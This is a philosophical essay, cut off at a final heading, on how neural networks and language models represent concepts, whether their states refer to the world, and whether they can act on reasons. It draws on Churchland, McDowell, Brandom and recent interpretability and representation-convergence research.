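The change from "black" to "belongs to the opponent" made the probes work in a case where anyone could check the answer. It is usually harder to know which concept a network has. Räz discusses a network that learned to recognise airfields and hangars, and apparently acquired the concept of an aeroplane as it did so. The researchers inferred this from the parts of the pictures that activated a certain unit. But the network may have been responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars, which happen to be aeroplanes in these pictures. As with Quine's rabbits and rabbit parts, the examples fit more than one concept. Some automatic methods also choose from a fixed list of concepts, so they give the best match even if the right concept isn't listed.

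A researcher can try to solve this by choosing her own examples. In a method that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, she collects pictures that fall under a concept and others that don't, and finds the direction in activation space that separates them. She can then test whether moving along this direction changes the network's answers. The method showed that one network relied on the colour red to recognise fire engines. But Freiesleben points out that if the concept is "basketball" and the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction may stand for orange instead. A more varied collection would rule this out, but it can't rule out every alternative. Räz recommends combining methods that are likely to go wrong in different ways. This is sensible, but it won't reveal a concept that nobody has thought of.

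Freiesleben thinks that networks probably have many useful concepts that people don't use. For example, if someone adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, a network may classify it as a gibbon, although people see no difference. According to a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, the network is often responding to fine textures that do go with certain kinds of object, so they are useful for classification even though people don't rely on them. Freiesleben speculates that there are more useful concepts of this kind than human ones. This fits Churchland's expectation that our everyday categories are only some of the possible ones, and not the best. If Freiesleben is right, researchers who look for human concepts may get a misleading picture of the full range of concepts in a network.

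A concept may not correspond to a single direction, either. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sunday and Monday, which would be at opposite ends of a straight line, are neighbours on the circle, and a model can find the day four days after Saturday by moving four steps round to Wednesday. When the researchers changed a model's position on the circle, its answers changed accordingly. Researchers can easily miss such an arrangement if they look only for separate directions. It is closer to Churchland's maps than a list of features is.

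### Putting concepts together

Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that networks could explain the systematicity of thought. Millière and Buckner review tests in which researchers trained transformers on artificial sets of sentences and held back certain combinations for testing. The networks were almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, but failed almost completely when they needed a new structure, such as a deeper nesting of phrases. The format of the answers seems to have caused part of this failure, because the networks did much better after researchers changed the format without changing the meanings.

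In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated languages, so that it had to learn to infer the rules of a new language from a few examples. It became as accurate as people and made similar mistakes. Critics have since found that it fails on trivial variations of what it learned. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the transformer isn't systematic, but people aren't perfectly systematic either.

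Suppose a text states that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome. A model that recorded only the four names would not have the information to match each person with a city. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2023 that language models add one vector to the representations of Alice and Paris and a different one to those of Bob and Rome, which lets a later layer match the pairs. This resembles Smolensky's method, but here the vectors resulted from training, which answers the worry that error correction might never produce anything like it. It is still unclear whether such a network combines concepts in a new way or merely implements symbols, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would say.

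### Do different networks arrive at the same geometry?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a single way of representing the world, whether they learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same world, and larger networks represent that world more accurately.

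To compare vision and language networks, Huh and colleagues took captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others whose vectors were nearest in a vision network, and for its caption, the ten others whose vectors were nearest in a language network. The score is the fraction of those ten captions that belong to those ten pictures, so two matches give 0.2. With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on average. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision networks, and among 78 vision networks, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. But the highest score between language and vision was only 0.16, and they left open whether the gap between that and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

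They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every scene has exactly one picture and one description. Some networks learn to make two things similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose cats and whiskers each occur in one scene in 100, and occur together in one in 200. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in one in 10,000. They occur together 50 times as often as that, so their similarity is the logarithm of 50, about 3.9. In the idealised world, this number would be the same for pictures and words, so networks of this kind trained on either would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours and found that how often colours occur together in photographs and in text roughly reproduces the arrangement that people perceive.

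Real pictures can have many different descriptions, and one description can fit many pictures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech" or to put a total eclipse fully into words. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related result for another family of training methods. Two networks that learn from matching pairs showing the same states of the same world arrive at the same arrangement, apart from a rotation. A text network with 109 million adjustable settings, trained in this way, agreed with vision better than language models 660 times its size did. This suggests that predicting the next word is an inefficient way to reach whatever common geometry there is.

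### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

Two critiques from 2026 have made the original evidence look weaker. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even if the networks have nothing in common. Vectors with more dimensions show more accidental similarity, and reporting the best match among all pairs of layers gives networks with more layers more chances to score well. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times, so that each picture had the wrong one, and recorded the scores. If 95% of these scores are below 0.3, a real score of 0.4 is corrected to (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.14.

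Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall geometry, but stayed at about 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

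Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, think that even this goes too far. Among only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a picture of a car may be the only other pictures of vehicles. When the researchers searched 15 million pictures, agreement between vision networks and language models on the ten nearest fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision network's nearest match might now be a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Some decline might be unavoidable in a larger collection, but pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between the two kinds of network also remained stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection (150,000 pictures). So both kinds group pictures into similar broad categories but organise the details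 differently.

Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. When Koepke and colleagues measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, they also found that recent language models no longer followed the trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend does continue in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but it too reports that a language model and a vision network are much less alike than two networks of the same kind. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues trace the mismatch to the data and therefore expect it to persist in larger networks.

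Some evidence suggests more detailed agreement. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgements, even when one picture has several captions. Overall, though, the evidence supports broad similarity more than detailed agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers don't yet agree on what the networks are supposedly converging to.

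### A better reply to Fodor and Lepore

Churchland's reply to Fodor and Lepore relied on Laakso and Cottrell's experiments, which gave only weak evidence about networks with very different inputs. Vision and language networks differ far more in their inputs than most people do, so even rough agreement between these networks strengthens his case.

Work on translation between spaces may help Churchland more. Measures of shared neighbours, like Laakso and Cottrell's method, only work if we already know which points belong together. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator between the vector spaces of different text models without any matched pairs. The translated vectors were often very close to the real ones, with a similarity of up to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Dominik Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures with words, also without matched pairs. These results suggest that a large,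 irregular space usually has only one good match, as Churchland's answer to the problem of the limes and lemons requires. But Koepke and colleagues warn that such methods have worked only in restricted settings. Schnaus and colleagues, for example, used standard sets of about 100 categories.

Fodor and Lepore can still argue that similarity isn't enough for meaning. "Dead" and "comatose" are probably close neighbours in every language model, so even if models agree on which words are neighbours, that doesn't determine which of the two a point stands for. And if the fine details differ between networks, the differences matter most here, because those details are needed to tell close neighbours apart.

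*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection, that convergence doesn't settle what the networks represent. Suppose two networks both respond to flies and, less often, to bees. Even if their geometries are identical, we can't tell from this whether they represent flies and are sometimes wrong, or represent flies-or-bees and are always right. To decide, we need to know what the state that responds is for. The translation results may help match points in one network to points in another, but they don't explain how either point can misrepresent something.

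### What Churchland gains and what McDowell can accept

Churchland was right that networks represent things by patterns over many units and that training places similar things together. The interventions also show that at least some of this structure guides what a network does. But he expected concepts to be regions around prototypes, and researchers have had more success treating them as directions. One vector can contain "plural", "French" and "bridge" at once, and a researcher can often change one of these with little effect on the others. The contents of a network are therefore more separable than his early examples suggested.

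The evidence from large networks also weakens one argument for eliminating beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon found no separate item in Network A that stored the fact that dogs have fur. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed some of the weights in one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change also affected its answers to differently worded questions. This looks more like changing a single belief. In later tests, however, such changes often failed to alter the model's answers about what follows from the new fact, whereas a person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would normally also conclude that it was in Italy. Beliefs may therefore have a partial counterpart in these networks, which is more than Churchland predicted in 1981.

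McDowell could accept all these findings, but he would class them as enabling explanations, like the one that describes the signals in the frog's optic nerve. Othello-GPT's activations explain how it produces legal moves, but not what makes them legal, which is a set of rules that players accept and hold each other to. A player who notices that her move flips no discs will take it back because the rules require it. Probes and interventions show that the state of the board affects the network's output, but they were not designed to show whether the network treats the rules as a reason.

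Someone on Churchland's side could answer that interventions can also reveal mistakes. Suppose a language model writes "are" after a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from the activations, and changing them to "singular" corrects the verb, we can reasonably say that the network had misrepresented the subject. Millière and Buckner describe this procedure, but they add that it works only if we already have a standard of correctness, which they would derive from what training selected the state to do. McDowell could point out that the researcher relied on English grammar, not the activations, to decide which verb was right when she labelled the sentences for her probe.

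A child also gets her grammar from other speakers, so this doesn't show that the standard is beyond the reach of science. McDowell would have to say that the child differs from the network because she can later ask whether "are" is the right word here and change her mind if somebody gives her a good reason.

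## Whether a language model's states refer to anything, 2020–2026

English usage determines whether "are" is the right word in "The cats are asleep", but whether the sentence is true depends on the cats. A network trained only on text has had no direct contact with cats, so it is not obvious how any of its states could be about them.

### The octopus and the dictionary

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a story. Two English speakers stranded alone on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how each person will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and writes the answers itself. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) describe the difficulty in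 *Meaning without reference in large language models*: the octopus's skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help it find a coconut among other objects.

The argument against language models runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that learns only from text receives only form, that is, which symbols occur with which others.
2. Form does not determine what the symbols are about.
3. Meaning connects forms with something outside them. (Bender and Koller had in mind chiefly what speakers intend to communicate.)
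4. So a model cannot learn meaning from text alone.

Bender and Koller also expected a practical question, such as how to build a coconut catapult, to expose the octopus. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version, the castaways may never notice the switch, so the only question left is whether the octopus's messages are about coconuts.

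The psychologist Stevan Harnad described a similar problem for older AI systems in 1990. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads her to more Chinese characters and never to the things they stand for. Harnad suggested connecting the symbols with sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one kind of representation with another and does not explain how the sensory ones come to be about anything. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, solves the problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is what the problem requires but thinks they have not solved it.

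### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning depends on reference in the way the octopus argument requires. There is no object one could point to for "justice", and perpetual motion machines can't exist. Even "postage stamp" is hard to explain by its referents. A country could issue stamps made of glass or larger than a house, and we would still recognise them as stamps, because people pay for them and use them to have letters delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a word's meaning comes mostly from the role its concept plays among other concepts, such as payment, letter and delivery. People's concepts shape what they write, so a model that learns to predict their writing can recover many of these roles, and with them part of the meaning of many words.

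On this view, reference is one optional part of a word's role. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it may know many other things about coconuts. Similarly, people who had never heard of hydrogen still knew many things about water.

An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in 2022 supports the claim that text contains such relations. They gave GPT-3, a language model trained only on text, a few colour words with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue, such as (255, 0, 0) for red. GPT-3 then did well at producing the codes for other colour words. Since the examples covered so few colours, the model had probably already learned how colours relate to one another and needed the examples only to connect them with the codes.

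The familiar objection is that the same relations can hold among different things, so the points for limes, lemons and bricks could also stand for a cat, a dog and a car. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) apply this objection even to "and", which ought to be the easiest case because it refers to no object. A circuit that outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, computes "and" if 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". If we swap what 1 and 0 stand for, the same circuit computes "or", because its output is true whenever at least one input is true. In an electrical panel, the numbers may stand only for high and low voltage. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that "and" in a model's output means nothing unless the sentences it joins already mean something.

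A model relates "and" to thousands of other words, which rules out many readings that a single circuit allows. But more relations between words can't show that any of the words are about the world. Conceptual role plausibly explains part of meaning, but it has to be supplemented by something outside the text.

### Words with a history

According to *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023), text itself already connects words to what they refer to. In the paper's example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which claims that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. The claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result, but it is still about Peano. Luke's word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing Luke believes about him is actually true of Gödel. If ants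 happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be referring to anyone.

The explanation comes from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1970s that what a word refers to depends largely on its history. Luke picked up "Peano" from people who had picked it up from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Putnam added that speakers rely on experts, which is why his word "elm" referred to elms even though he couldn't tell an elm from a beech.

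Mandelkern and Linzen apply to language models the view that a word refers if its user belongs to a community whose use of the word goes back to the referent, even if the user has never experienced the referent. The text in a model's training comes from such a community. If the model counts as a member, its words refer too, no matter how isolated it is. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that it counts as a member, but they think its fairly ordinary conversation is evidence that it does.

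The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that chatbots can share our concepts but plain language models cannot. A chatbot depends on what users tell it about particular parts of the world, and it can defer to experts by no longer using a word where they say it doesn't apply. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), Søgaard answers that a plain language model also learns from experts, because they wrote some of its training text.

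Søgaard thinks the appeal to history counts too many networks as referring. If training goes wrong, a network might learn only that a capital letter often follows a full stop, yet its training text would still have the right history. Mandelkern and Linzen could exclude this network from the community, but only because of what it failed to learn, so history would no longer be enough by itself.

Kripke also required that a speaker intend to use a name as the person they heard it from did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor, because he lacks that intention. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require an implicit intention to use words as one's community does, of the kind we attribute to small children who couldn't explain what a community is. They leave open whether a language model can have such an intention.

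### What training selected a state to do

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about the model's internal states instead of its words. They rely on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on a history of selection. Smoke carries information about fire without representing it. Certain nerve cells in the visual system carry information about edges, and evolution kept them because they carry it. If such a cell fires when there is no edge, it has failed at its function and misrepresented the scene.

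By 2026 they had published the final version of the paper. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post with the same title, summarize its argument, which has these steps:

1. A state represents something if it carries information about it, and if selection kept the state because this information helped the system.
2. People who live in the world write text, so states that a model learns from text carry information about the world indirectly.
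3. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, favours states that produce accurate answers.
4. So some of a chatbot's states represent things in the world.

The third step is the most doubtful, because people often judge the answers and can only reward what they believe to be accurate. Suppose they rate answers to 100 questions and are wrong about five. A state that tracks the facts would lead to 95 approvals and one that tracks the raters' opinions would lead to 100, so training would favour the second. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the facts mostly explain the opinions. They could also point to training in which a computer checks the answer, for example by running a program the model has written. The argument is more convincing for subjects in which a computer can check the answers than for history or politics.

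They suggest more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough, even without fine-tuning. Othello-GPT is the kind of case they have in mind, because tracking the board helped it predict legal moves and no one rated its outputs.

Søgaard imagines a language model that already converses so well that fine-tuning it as a chatbot changes none of its weights. If only chatbots refer, the model refers after fine-tuning but did not before, although its weights are the same. If both versions were then copied many times online, some copies would refer and others wouldn't, and nobody could tell which by examining them. Søgaard finds this absurd. Someone who thinks reference depends on function can answer that a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money either. But people have reasons to care whether a banknote is genuine, whereas it would make no practical difference which of the two models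 they had. The example makes a model's history look irrelevant in this case, even if it doesn't refute the theory.

Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid claiming that reference is evidence of understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. It does achieve something, because a state that represents Paris can also misrepresent it. We can then say that a model's answer is false, and not merely that we would find its words misleading.

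### Meaning and the speaker's intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs of language models are meaningless, because words have meaning on a particular occasion only if somebody produces them with suitable intentions and beliefs, and language models have neither.

Their first premise rests on cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words, because any series of sounds could belong to countless possible languages. For example, a Canadian who says something is in the boot means footwear, but a British speaker may mean the trunk of a car.

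They don't require speakers to think about their intentions. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her implicit intention consists in one of these concepts leading her to speak.

For the second premise, they argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only when the word enters the model. Attention then changes the vector according to the surrounding words, so "bat" has a different vector in a sentence that mentions a cave than in one that mentions cricket.

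The two vectors can lead to different continuations, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that both vectors still represent only patterns of tokens, not animals or cricket bats. They point out that a transformer can process proteins or the brain activity of a fish in the same way, with nothing to indicate which it is processing. But a circuit in the brain can do the same arithmetic for the eye or the ear, as Egan observed, and this doesn't prevent a person from seeing. The functional theory is meant to settle whether the vectors represent bats, so the argument from intention succeeds only if that theory fails.

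Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a chatbot's words seem meaningful because we habitually supply the meaning. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, we take the word to mean the animals because no other reading would make the answer relevant. They call this "ersatz" meaning and accept that people can learn from it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggested in 2024 that a language model's outputs might derive their meaning from its training text in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if people had used the same English sentences with quite different meanings, a model would have learned the same weights, so it isn't sensitive to meaning. But the photocopier would also have produced the same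 page, so this test would make the photocopy meaningless too. The better reason to distinguish the two is that a model composes new sentences that no author intended.

### Which answers fit together

Søgaard sorts the debate by four questions. Does a language model grasp relations between expressions? Do its words or states refer because its internal structure matches the world? Do they refer because of outside causes, such as the history of its training text? Or do outside causes give reference only to chatbots? Four yes-or-no questions allow 16 combinations, but nobody can answer yes to both of the last two, which removes four. Søgaard finds that people have defended five of the remaining twelve, and he adds a sixth:

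| Examples | Relations between expressions | Reference through internal structure | Reference through outside causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | No | No | No |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Yes | No | No |
| Søgaard's earlier work | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes | No | Chatbots only |
| Søgaard | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some people's views don't match their rows well. Coelho Mollo and Millière already allowed in 2023 that a model might sometimes refer without human feedback. Søgaard suspects that those in the first row would accept the second row's view if pressed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not, since they deny that even "and" means anything in a model's output.

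There is a good case for combining the two sources of reference, history and internal structure. Suppose two models learn from the sentence "Benny slams the door." One comes to expect "door" after "slams", while the other expects it after "Benny". The first has learned something more useful about doors, and internal structure explains the difference, since the models have the same history. Structure explains much less about Luke, whose beliefs fit Gödel better than Peano. Søgaard therefore suggests that structure matters more to the reference of words such as colour terms, and history to that of names.

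Søgaard also distinguishes weak reference, in which the model's vectors match another representation of the world, such as a vision network's, from strong reference, which is to the world itself. His evidence concerns weak reference, and later results from Koepke and colleagues suggest that even this match is often coarse. A match with a vision network also doesn't explain what the vision network's own states are about. Søgaard's position needs the outside causes to account for strong reference.

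The same combination can include the theory of functions, because that theory explains how internal states can be wrong, and a community's history explains what a public word such as "elm" refers to. The argument from intention is harder to include, unless training can give a model implicit intentions.

### What images, tools and action add

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensory data are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, so a camera alone would not solve the octopus's problem. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does throughout life, and engineers who use millions of these recordings to train a network to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect the word "coconut" with the look and weight of coconuts, but it would only be predicting recordings, as a language model predicts text. The recordings would still carry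 far more information about the world than text does.

That extra information still matters, because an octopus that had seen labelled photographs might well find the coconut. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, it would have gained another part of the concept.

Tools also connect a model to current conditions. Asked for today's temperature in Oslo, a text-only model can only produce a likely number. If it can consult a weather service, its answer varies with the actual temperature. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, this gives the model's states a new function only if training selected them for using such information.

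Action can provide a standard of success that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If a robot reaches for a cup and its gripper closes on empty air, the state that guided it was wrong about where the cup was. But the robot must learn from such results. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model gains no new power to refer if engineers simply attach it to a robot and use it to translate instructions into commands.

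By 2026 some models were learning from images, language, a robot's own bodily states and records of its movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models. At least some of these models' states survive training because they help the robot bring about a particular result. More language models now also accept images and use search, external memory and programs they can run, so the text-only octopus is a poor description of many current systems. But a chatbot that can examine a photograph of a coconut has not necessarily learned from handling anything, so robots that learn by handling objects are a better test of what action contributes.

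It is also less clear which parts of these systems represent things. Suppose a model looks up a train time, saves it in a file, and reads the file an hour later. In between, the information is in the file and not in the model's activations. Coelho Mollo and Millière think different parts of such a system may get their content in different ways.

### A secondhand map and a view of the world

Churchland would have little sympathy with the claim that form can never produce meaning. The premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics comes from the American philosopher John Searle. Søgaard credits it to Churchland and Patricia Churchland, who quoted it in 1990 to attack it. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room to test the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves, sees no light and rejects the theory. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too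 low to see. Our feeling that the octopus understands nothing may likewise be a poor guide to what a much larger system could do.

On Churchland's theory of maps, a model's states could be about the world if their structure fits it and the right causes connect them with it. There is some evidence of such structure. In 2021 Bastien Liétard and colleagues used representations from several language models to predict the coordinates of cities and which countries share a border, and they did so better than chance. Predictions from larger models were more accurate.

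Such a model is rather like a mapmaker who has never been to sea and draws a coast from ships' logs. Her map is about the coast and may be more accurate than any one captain's, because she can compare all the logs. But she will repeat a mistake that every captain made, and she can't sail out to check. Churchland could therefore grant that a model trained on text can have an accurate map drawn from other people's reports, and still expect a system that sees and acts to make a better one.

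McDowell could accept that a model's words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish this from the claim that the model itself refers, which they leave aside. The word "cathedral" in a guidebook refers to a cathedral, but the guidebook has no view of the city. Likewise, inheriting reference from people would not by itself give a model a view of the world. Adding a camera and a robotic arm would not be enough either, since McDowell would class them with the fibres in the frog's optic nerve, as things that might enable a creature to see.

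McDowell accepts that knowledge can be gained at second hand, so that is not his objection to the model. In *Knowledge by Hearsay*, he holds that a tourist who asks a passer-by the way to the cathedral can come to know where it is just by being told. But the tourist must be sensitive to reasons for doubting the answer, such as following the directions and finding a car park. McDowell would want to know whether anything could be a reason for the model in the same way.

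## Whether a language model can act on reasons, 2021–2026

If someone asks a language model whether 91 is a prime number, it will probably answer that it isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91. That is an excellent reason, but it could be related to the answer in several ways:

- The answer accords with the reason. A program that prints "not prime" for every number also gets 91 right, although divisors play no part in how it works.
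- A state that encodes the reason causes the answer. Suppose a network has a state that carries the information that 7 divides 91, and the answer changes when researchers erase that state.
- The speaker takes the fact to be a reason and answers on that basis. A schoolgirl who sees why divisors matter will use the same consideration for 119, which is 7 × 17. If she finds that she multiplied wrongly, she will withdraw her answer or look for another divisor.

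The interventions on Othello-GPT showed that a state encoding the board influences which moves the network predicts. Acting on a reason takes more than this, because a state can encode a reason and cause an action in the wrong way. In Donald Davidson's 1973 example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go and cause his hands to slip, but he does not let go for that reason.

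### Tools and players

Most philosophers who have asked whether AI systems can enter the space of reasons start from Brandom's view that making a claim commits the speaker to defending it. One answer is that the systems are tools. Although a program that reports no sign of cancer in a photograph of someone's skin seems to be claiming knowledge, it takes on no obligation to justify its report. A doctor may use the report as a premise, but the doctor has to answer for the diagnosis. In the same way, people lock the door when their dog barks without holding the dog responsible for a false alarm.

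This argument was easier to accept in 2021, when typical examples included systems that recommended books but couldn't discuss them. A chatbot, by contrast, can answer the doctor's next question. Supporters of the tool view can reply that producing a justification differs from being obliged to give one. They also worry that nobody can check how a large network reached its output, which would leave the doctor responsible for something she can't explain.

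Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that a network's complexity does not prevent a system from being a rational agent, and that such a system belongs in the space of reasons as long as it is able to join in the game of exchanging them. The point about complexity seems right, since nobody can trace a colleague's conclusion through her neurons either, and we ask her for her reasons instead. The remaining question is what a system has to do to count as playing the game.

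*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* (2026) argues that language models do not take part in giving and asking for reasons. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends and extends this argument, which relies on Brandom's distinction between following a rule and behaving regularly. Children learn a language from people who treat what they say as right or wrong and expect them to answer for it, whereas models learn which words tend to follow which others. On this view, the norms a model picks up are statistical, so it doesn't have even a partial grasp of the norms of inference.

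The paper therefore calls a chatbot's claims simulations of assertion. They look like assertions, since the chatbot offers reasons and withdraws claims when challenged, but no one has undertaken a commitment by making them. Sambrotta considers some alternatives:

- A chatbot might assert things on somebody else's behalf, as a spokesman does. But it is usually unclear who that would be.
- It might make "proto-assertions", like a small child who is still learning to talk. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne proposed a graded view of this kind in 2024. Sambrotta objects that the child already has some sensitivity to the norms of inference.
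- Users might be playing a game of make-believe in which they treat the output as the words of a speaker. Sambrotta finds this helpful, because it explains why the output is so much like assertion.

Sambrotta calls such outputs "degenerate speech acts". An actor who pronounces two people married on stage uses the right words but doesn't marry them, because he has no authority to do so. Similarly, a chatbot's output has the form of a claim but lacks the commitment that would make it one.

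This argument is weak where it infers what a model has learned from how it learns. Predicting the next word of a proof can require a model to keep track of what follows from what, so training a model to predict words doesn't guarantee that it learns only statistics about words. Sambrotta can answer that such a model still only conforms to the norms. But that objection would apply to a model trained in any other way, so the description of its training adds little to the argument.

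Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, find more of Brandom's norms in how chatbots are trained. Developers usually fine-tune a chatbot with human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the answer they prefer a higher score. If it scores the preferred answer *w* and the other *l*, its error is −ln σ(*w* − *l*), where σ is the S-shaped function from the cat example. Training reduces this error, which is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 for scores of 2 and 1 but −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 for scores of 1 and 2. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. Arai and Tsugawa interpret a low score as a sanction, like a listener's objection, and conclude that the interaction between models and people establishes which outputs are correct.

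They combine this with a consensus theory of truth, on which the norms of a community of speakers determine what is true. They point out that if someone replaced "Apples are red" throughout the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably adopt the change. They apply McDowell's image of frictionless spinning to such a model, because it has no senses and gets all its information about the world from people. But the apple example makes the consensus theory look like a poor account of truth, since apples would still be red. Brandom thinks a community can be wrong, so he wouldn't accept the theory in this simple form either.

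The sanctions also differ. If a girl's friends object to something she said, she can defend the claim, which is still hers. A low score during training changes the chatbot's weights whether or not anything in the chatbot registers the score as criticism. After release, a user's objection becomes part of the conversation but does not normally change the weights. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models are rational agents and acknowledge that Brandom's theory is about separate propositions, whereas a network processes continuous vectors.

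The British philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a position between these. As *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* summarizes his view, he accepts that current models have no beliefs or intentions but denies that their outputs are meaningless. He compares them to rumours. No single person needs to have intended a rumour, yet people can understand it, doubt it and try to trace its source. The comparison works better for a single sentence of chatbot output that someone wants to check than for a long conversation, because a user can ask a chatbot what it meant and get an answer, which is impossible with a rumour.

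### What McDowell's demand adds

If users hold a chatbot to what it has said and it responds as a competent speaker would, a follower of Brandom will have difficulty saying what is missing. Sambrotta says the chatbot lacks normative status, but Brandom's theory was supposed to explain that status by how people treat one another.

How other people treat a subject can't satisfy McDowell's condition for acting on reasons. *Conceptual Capacities in Perception* describes an animal that runs from danger. Danger is a reason to run, so the animal responds to a reason, but not to the reason "as such". A rational subject may also run at once, but she could have asked whether she should. As with the frisbee, her answer to "Why did you run?" should normally express something she already knew.

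In *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?*, Kublikowski (2025) takes a position close to McDowell's, although he draws on Brandom. He thinks the fundamental difference between human intelligence and AI is that people are aware of their own rational activity. He supports this mostly by describing how language models work, which doesn't show whether such a system could have this awareness.

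McDowell would say that no experiment on a mechanism can show what acting for a reason consists in, but experiments can still count against a particular claim to have acted for a reason. Davidson argued in 1963 that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action without acting on that reason, and that the reason she did act on is the one that caused her to act. If this is right, a speaker who cites a reason that had no influence on her answer did not answer for that reason. Researchers can test whether a reason influenced a language model's answer, but influence alone does not show that the model answered for that reason. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold, though he does not do so for that reason.

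### A sum and its explanation

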